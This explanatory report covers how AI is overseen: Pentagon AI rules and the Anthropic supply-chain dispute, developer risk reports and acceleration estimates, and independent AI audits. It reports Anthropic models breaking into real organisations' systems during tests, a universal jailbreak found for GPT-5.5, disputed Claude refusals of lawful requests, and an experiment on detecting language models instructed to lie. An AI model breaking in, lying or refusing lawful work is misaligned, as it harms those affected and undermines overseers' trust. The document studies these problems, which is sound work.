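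A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also treat code from an AI model as unverified, and suppliers must let designated officials audit the use of their services. These duties would help an investigator trace a faulty line to the model that wrote it, but would not explain why the model wrote it.

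The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to trustworthy systems. GAO reports that under the strategy, the term means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". GAO still treats the 2020 principles as the basis of the department's approach.

Congress has asked for more systematic checks. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a team for AI model assessment and oversight by June 2026. The team must produce a common framework for assessing models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to run its own operational tests. As of October, only the Senate version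 included this provision, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command could test weapons quickly, but it would be judging weapons it wanted to use.

### Legal reviews and responsibility

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. To judge whether an AI weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, reviewers need test evidence of how often it confuses them.

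Hegseth ordered faster reviews of counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Engineers can usually tell whether a new motor or warhead is a material change, but when a developer retrains a model, they may have to repeat much of the testing to find out.

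The United Kingdom has ratified the protocol and has also written general rules for military AI. Its Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in November 2024 to put into practice five principles from 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires the relevant people to have an appropriate grasp of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means to achieve it. What counts as "appropriate" is open to argument, and the ministry applies the policy to itself. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

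If the attack on the building was unlawful, responsibility falls on the state and possibly on the officer, because the law applies to people and states, not software. The officer had a duty to take feasible precautions to check the target, and a court would have to decide whether reading the summary was enough. Her defence would be stronger if she could cite an independent test of the model.

The developer is harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some claims over defective designs. The supplier must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. Nobody has written precise specifications for everything a language model may say,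 so it is uncertain how far this protection would cover an AI developer. The warning condition gives developers a reason to tell the Pentagon about known faults, but no reason to search for others.

### What GAO found

For its October report, GAO surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets in a 2021 memo, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

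Ten projects out of several hundred are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is. GAO's findings about the oversight office are firmer. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of 10 authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the council's duties but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

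An earlier GAO report, from June, covers the office that independently tests weapons of all kinds. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, and it had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

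### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about a supplier's power over a model in military use. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted it available for "all lawful uses". After talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier's products. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

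The Pentagon argued that commanders could not rely on a model that might refuse a lawful task. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the conservative site PJ Media, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept two restrictions, arguing that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. It also said the government was punishing it for its opinions.

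Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled against the government under a statute that defines a supply chain risk in terms of an adversary's sabotage or subversion. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under a broader statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions. The majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions.

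Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons later, and that developers would avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded.

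Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

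An audit could have settled only part of this dispute. Independent tests could measure how often Claude refuses lawful requests and whether frontier models are reliable enough to choose targets on their own, but they could not settle whether a company or a government should decide what a model may do. A test of today's version also would not bind the company when it released the next one. To protect itself against later changes, the Pentagon could keep its own fixed copy of a model, which would miss later repairs, or it could rely on contracts. NSPM-11 uses contracts, which, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), must bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

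### Speed, secrecy and security clearances

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, meaning that the Pentagon would accept more faults in new equipment so that troops could have it sooner. This reasoning is persuasive for counter-drone weapons, because a base under attack may lose more people waiting for a perfect system than using a flawed one. In his September memo, Hegseth told officials to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of use. He also required a signed explanation for every refusal, which may make approval the easier choice.

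Defenders of testing reply that it speeds adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a national commission that warned in 2021 that leaders would not adopt unpredictable AI systems and operators would not use them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The commission's prediction has not held up very well, since the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI while almost half of its plan for responsible AI was incomplete. But the number of uses does not measure whether soldiers trust the systems or how often they fail.

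Audits can also spread secrets. An enemy who obtained a report on the conditions in which a targeting model fails would learn how to defeat the model, and spies could try to steal the weights from an auditor who had a copy. Some openness seems possible, because GAO used its surveys to give Congress and the public overall results without describing any weapon's weaknesses. A detailed technical audit would have to stay classified, so the public would learn little more than that it had taken place.

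Few outsiders could carry out such an audit. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. His bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the job to the National Security Agency. But the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its civilian posts, and skilled testers who work for the government are not available to anyone else. Officials could instead give more outside testers security clearances, but those testers would depend on the Pentagon for access and perhaps for their next contract.

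## What developers publish about their models

If a developer won't accept an audit, a bank can still read what the developer publishes. There are four main types of document, and developers write nearly all of them.

| Document | When the developer writes it | Evidence behind it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before it trains the models concerned, with later revisions | Mostly judgement about which dangers matter | Whether a new version weakens an old promise |
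| System card | When it releases a model | Tests on that model, some of them by outsiders | Scores on public tests, by running the tests again |
| Risk report | Every few months, about all its models | Test results, incidents and internal data | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts |
| Incident notice | After something has gone wrong | Logs of what the model did | Whether the organisation harmed gives the same account |

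Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but they still decide how much detail to give.

An incident that a developer discloses in one document can change its risk rating in another. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The next month it published a 186-page risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now rated the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "low" instead of "very low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents.

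In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap, so nobody could have learned of it from the documents it published during those months.

Anthropic argues for one claim at a time in its risk reports. The sabotage section of its February *Risk Report* (2026) starts with expectations based on experience with earlier models, then gives the results of pre-release tests.

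### One claim, from threshold to verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its own measurements did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development.

AI that speeds up AI research could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards against them, so Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated research. When Anthropic applied the threshold to Claude Opus 5 in July, it asked whether the model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a "dramatic" acceleration. In the September card, Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of progress as the test for the second condition. The doubling must be sustained and attributable to AI, which excludes short bursts and progress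 that came from extra chips or staff.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, one measure of the pace of development, combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. If the company's newer models gain points faster than its older ones did, development has accelerated. In informal staff polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The non-profit assessor METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

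Several estimates appeared within a few months. METR read a private version of the August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. The figure of 1.5 for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
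| August risk report, private version | Just under 2, and plausibly above it |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5, with no sustained doubling shown |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

These figures measure different things. The risk report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, while the last two figures measure the index's growth, whatever the cause.

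Anthropic added in the September card that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) reports that, for its part of that testing, it had access to the model for 10 business days through the interface that programmers use, and gave it five tasks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so "consistent" does not mean that METR confirmed the claim.

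METR was meanwhile conducting a longer investigation with far more access, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae reports that METR's index figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models.

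Even if the pace had exactly doubled, AI might not have doubled it. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, and AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10, in line with METR's rough guess of 80%. Without AI the index would rise by 12 points, so AI multiplies the pace by 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. If it contributed 2 of the original 10 points, the index would now rise by only 10 points without AI, and the multiple would be exactly 2. The growth of the index alone is not enough to determine which calculation is right.

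In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July, before it wrote the September card, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

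The September claim may still be true. If an estimate's error range includes 2, the estimate neither shows a doubling nor rules one out, and Anthropic could truthfully write that its measurements did not show one. But many readers would have thought the company was well below a doubling, when it had privately reported a month earlier that it was very close. METR had a similar objection to the public August report and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

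To accept the claim, an outsider has to trust Anthropic about the scores of unreleased models, how much of the gain came from AI and how much AI was already helping before. METR examined much of this evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

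### Is disclosure rising or falling?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most direct measure of disclosure. It gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, for example by disclosing the wages it pays for data labelling. For the latest edition, from December 2025, seven of the 13 companies submitted reports about their main models. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

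*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers' average transparency score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and how people used their models after release.

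Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Leaving those two out would raise the 2025 average only to about 45, so their low scores explain less than a third of the fall. It is uncertain how much of the rest reflects greater secrecy.

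The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades a wider range of conduct in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts examined public material on eight companies and survey answers from the five that replied (Fortune, 2025). The latest edition is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), it covers nine companies, and Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

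The Future of Life Institute's grades reward good practice as well as openness, so a company could publish more and still score lower. The institute notes, for instance, that its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging risk. A bank cannot learn from either index whether a model will leave missed payments out of its loan summaries.

Developers seem to have become more secretive about how they make their models, while some publish more about safety tests. Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer publishing more about safety, and it began issuing risk reports in 2026. Not all of its competitors do the same. In late 2025, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Anthropic's 150-page system card with Google's brief account of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

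### Why published results can mislead

A longer document can still omit important information. Mowshowitz complained that Google often named a test and called it useful without giving the result, and that Anthropic did the same in several places. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail for a reader to judge whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers do publish some unflattering results. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that, without the extra safeguards it applies in normal use, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

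Outsiders cannot repeat many of these tests. In one test of covert influence campaigns, for example, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 that had reduced safety training and is not available to customers. Even a government institute may be unable to check whether a developer has fixed a problem. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round safeguards in general, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but the public had no independent confirmation.

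A public test that anyone can repeat may still be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automated checks on the answers, and developers often quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct solutions. For example, a check might require a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

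That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score might partly reflect memory. Repeating the test would reproduce both errors. A test can also become too easy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

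Developers sometimes make mistakes about their own models. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025), Anthropic stated that the only problems it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training problems. In fact, it had also used the public test problems. The reported scores came from a separate set that was not in the training data, and Anthropic corrected the statement openly. But an outsider without access to the training data would have found it very hard to spot the error.

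### Seeing a system and governing it

More disclosure would solve some of these problems, but Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that it is the right aim. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they argue that people wrongly assume that seeing a system means understanding it and being able to govern it. A company can bury the important facts among many others, and a system may change after outsiders examine it. Even people who understand what they see may have no power to act. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying how a system works among the people and institutions that use it, as well as looking inside it.

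In the case of Opus 5.5, a careful reader could have found the sentence about a doubling and still not known how close Anthropic was to the threshold, and even a reader who did know could not have made the company act. Banks and armies are in a somewhat better position because they can test a model on their own files and refuse to buy it.

Defenders of disclosure reply that outsiders can hold a company to its public claims. Cotra could compare METR's findings with Anthropic's threshold only because Anthropic had published the threshold. Criticism can also lead to changes. Anthropic stated in its February report that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, and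 the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

What developers publish is most useful for holding them to account when it is precise and hard to withdraw. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that significantly help an attacker, but now covers only those that can substitute for scarce human experts, which makes it harder to cross. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. Mowshowitz could spot the discrepancy because both documents were public,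 but he could not make Anthropic restore the old threshold.

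## How independent audits work

Suppose the developer of the model that summarises loan files promises in its safety framework to measure how often each new version leaves out an important fact, and not to release any version that does so more than once in 1,000 summaries. A bank can read this promise but cannot tell whether the developer keeps it. An auditor who can see the developer's unpublished records has a much better chance of finding out.

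### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope: the risks, systems and parts of the company it will cover. If the scope is too narrow, a true finding can mislead. For example, the developer may sell a large model and a cheaper, faster one, and a good result for the large model is of little use to a bank that runs the cheaper one. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness. They also warn of configuration drift, in which the developer changes a model's standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use without changing its weights. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

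Even an audit this broad might not cover the loan summaries. Brundage and colleagues focus on serious harm from misuse, unintended behaviour, stolen or sabotaged models, and people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. One bank's missing payments would probably not qualify, so the bank would still need its own tests.

The auditor also needs a standard for judging the evidence. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but nobody has yet produced criteria for frontier AI that are both detailed and widely accepted. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies, without specifying what those policies should achieve. An auditor may therefore hold a developer only to its own promise, and a developer that had promised to stop at one omission in 50 would find it much easier to pass.

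A contract then sets out what the auditor may see. To check the promise about omissions, she needs the test records for earlier releases, details of any version the developer held back, and interviews with the staff who made those decisions. If the developer refuses any of these without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think she should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

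The auditor writes down her measures and pass marks before she sees any results, so that she cannot adjust them later to suit a conclusion. She then gives the model invented loan files that each contain a known missed payment. The developer must agree not to train on these files, and she can hide distinctive strings of text in them to check later whether it did. She must also confirm that the version she is testing is the one banks use.

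Even good tests have limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing the system around it, and then to testing several agents working together.

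The findings need interpretation too. Suppose the auditor counts five omissions in 3,000 summaries, when the promise allows an average of three. This is weak evidence of a breach, because a model that averaged exactly one omission per 1,000 summaries would still produce five or more in about 18% of such tests. A record showing that the developer skipped its own test before the March release would be much stronger evidence. The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the developer's objections and how she dealt with them.

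One recommendation is that the developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days, so the audit report should state which version and settings it covers and which changes would invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. Auditors would examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and automated tools would monitor deployed models continuously.

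### Four levels of assurance

If an auditor reports no evidence that a developer broke its promise, the significance of that finding depends on how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much weight to give an auditor's findings. Each level grades the auditor's confidence, not the developer's conduct, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

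| Level | Access | Time | Rough cost | What a reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions, with chain of thought and word probabilities; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The developer's statements are true |
| 2. Moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | Months | $1 million or more | The unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones, and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
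| 3. High | White-box access to all models; the training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring tools work, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4. Very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

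At level 1, the auditor of the summarising model would test the current version and accept the developer's word that it had tested the earlier ones. At level 2, she would check that claim against the records for some releases and repeat some of the tests. She would probably notice if a test was missing from those records, but not if the records were skilfully forged.

A level 3 auditor would watch releases as they happened and look for models the developer had not mentioned. One method is to check how the developer used its computing power. A developer with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If its logs cover only 2 million, the auditor can ask how the other 400,000 were used. A level 4 auditor would assume that a well-funded developer is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day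 need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become possible by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in it, and guessed that levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and there are few completed audits to check them against.

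### An experiment on access

Developers resist giving auditors the access that the higher levels require, so it matters how much each extra piece of access adds to an audit and whether something easier to obtain could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The researchers simulated each auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained on labelled examples to do the audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, starting with the model's final output and adding its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They also varied the number of queries available to the probe, which they called data, and the probe's size, which represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that gave equally good audits.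 Where such combinations exist, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

The researchers trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The probe had to estimate each model's bias, measured as the difference between its average outputs for the two groups. The difference would be 0.15 if a model approved 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other. A larger probe reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because an auditor who sees enough outputs already has most of what she needs to estimate a difference between averages.

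**Detecting falsified answers.** In the second task, the auditor asks about one applicant, and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer about a similar applicant who received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models to test whether the probe could detect the substitution.

The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

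With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it is about. Averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the model's raw numerical score, by 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often have been wrong. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

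The third task was to detect lies by four real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. In the main test, researchers instructed the models to deceive a user about whether a statement was true. An answer counted as a lie if the model got the statement wrong with this instruction but answered correctly without it. The probe's input included the question and the answer but not the instruction.

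| AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layer. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less to the probe's score on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Using the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule that gave auditors enough access to one model might not give them enough to another.

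The probe did much worse on unfamiliar types of lie. With all the data and full access, it averaged 0.99 on the type it had trained on, but 0.67 on new types, such as a model denying that it knew an answer. On one new type it did no better than chance for two of the models, and extra training transcripts tended to slightly worsen its results on new types. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor who tested a detector only on familiar lies would be far too confident in it.

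A law that gave every auditor the same level of access would suit some of these tasks badly. If it required full access for a bias audit, a developer would have to expose its model's internals for very little benefit, even though extra queries would help the auditor more. If it allowed only yes-or-no outputs, an auditor could not detect substituted answers, however many queries they made. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules set access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Those rules would be complicated, though, and auditors often discover what they need only after they start. Lawmakers could let auditors request more access during an audit and have someone independent settle disputes.

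The experiment is too limited to supply the numbers for such a law. The models in the first two tasks took five inputs and had fewer than 1,000 weights each. The simulated auditors could not interview staff or follow up a suspicion, but they had examples labelled with the right answers, which real auditors often lack. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to weights or training data, or the ability to train a model further, which Casper and colleagues consider important. Better detection methods might also achieve more with the same access.

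### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor with full access may still soften her report if a harsh one would lose her the next contract. Developers of frontier models usually choose their own auditors and negotiate the terms in private, and they can decline to hire the same auditors again. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

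Auditors' fees should not depend on what they find, but even under that rule, auditors may hope for repeat business. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit for AI might have to be higher. They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors.

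Donations can replace fees, and most of the evaluators now working with developers are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But evaluators still depend on developers for access to their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged this pressure when they said that, in deciding on edits to their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders again.

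A regulator, an insurer or a fund that the whole industry pays into could choose and pay the auditor instead. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such an alternative by the end of 2026. They also proposed a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publication

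Most outside evaluators have tested frontier models with the same access as ordinary users. An embedded evaluator could observe training, question staff and investigate the causes of an incident. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Both companies described access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

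Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and it acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

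In an open letter that month, evaluators asked, as minimum conditions, for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators also argued in an open letter that a developer should not embed firms with which it has other significant business, a condition that Accenture might not meet. At the end of September the leaders of six large technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. It included independent evaluation but did not specify how that evaluation should work.

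Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

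These replies leave much room for disagreement, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. One example is the evidence on the pace of research that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A developer that removed only real secrets could still remove the evidence that readers most needed.

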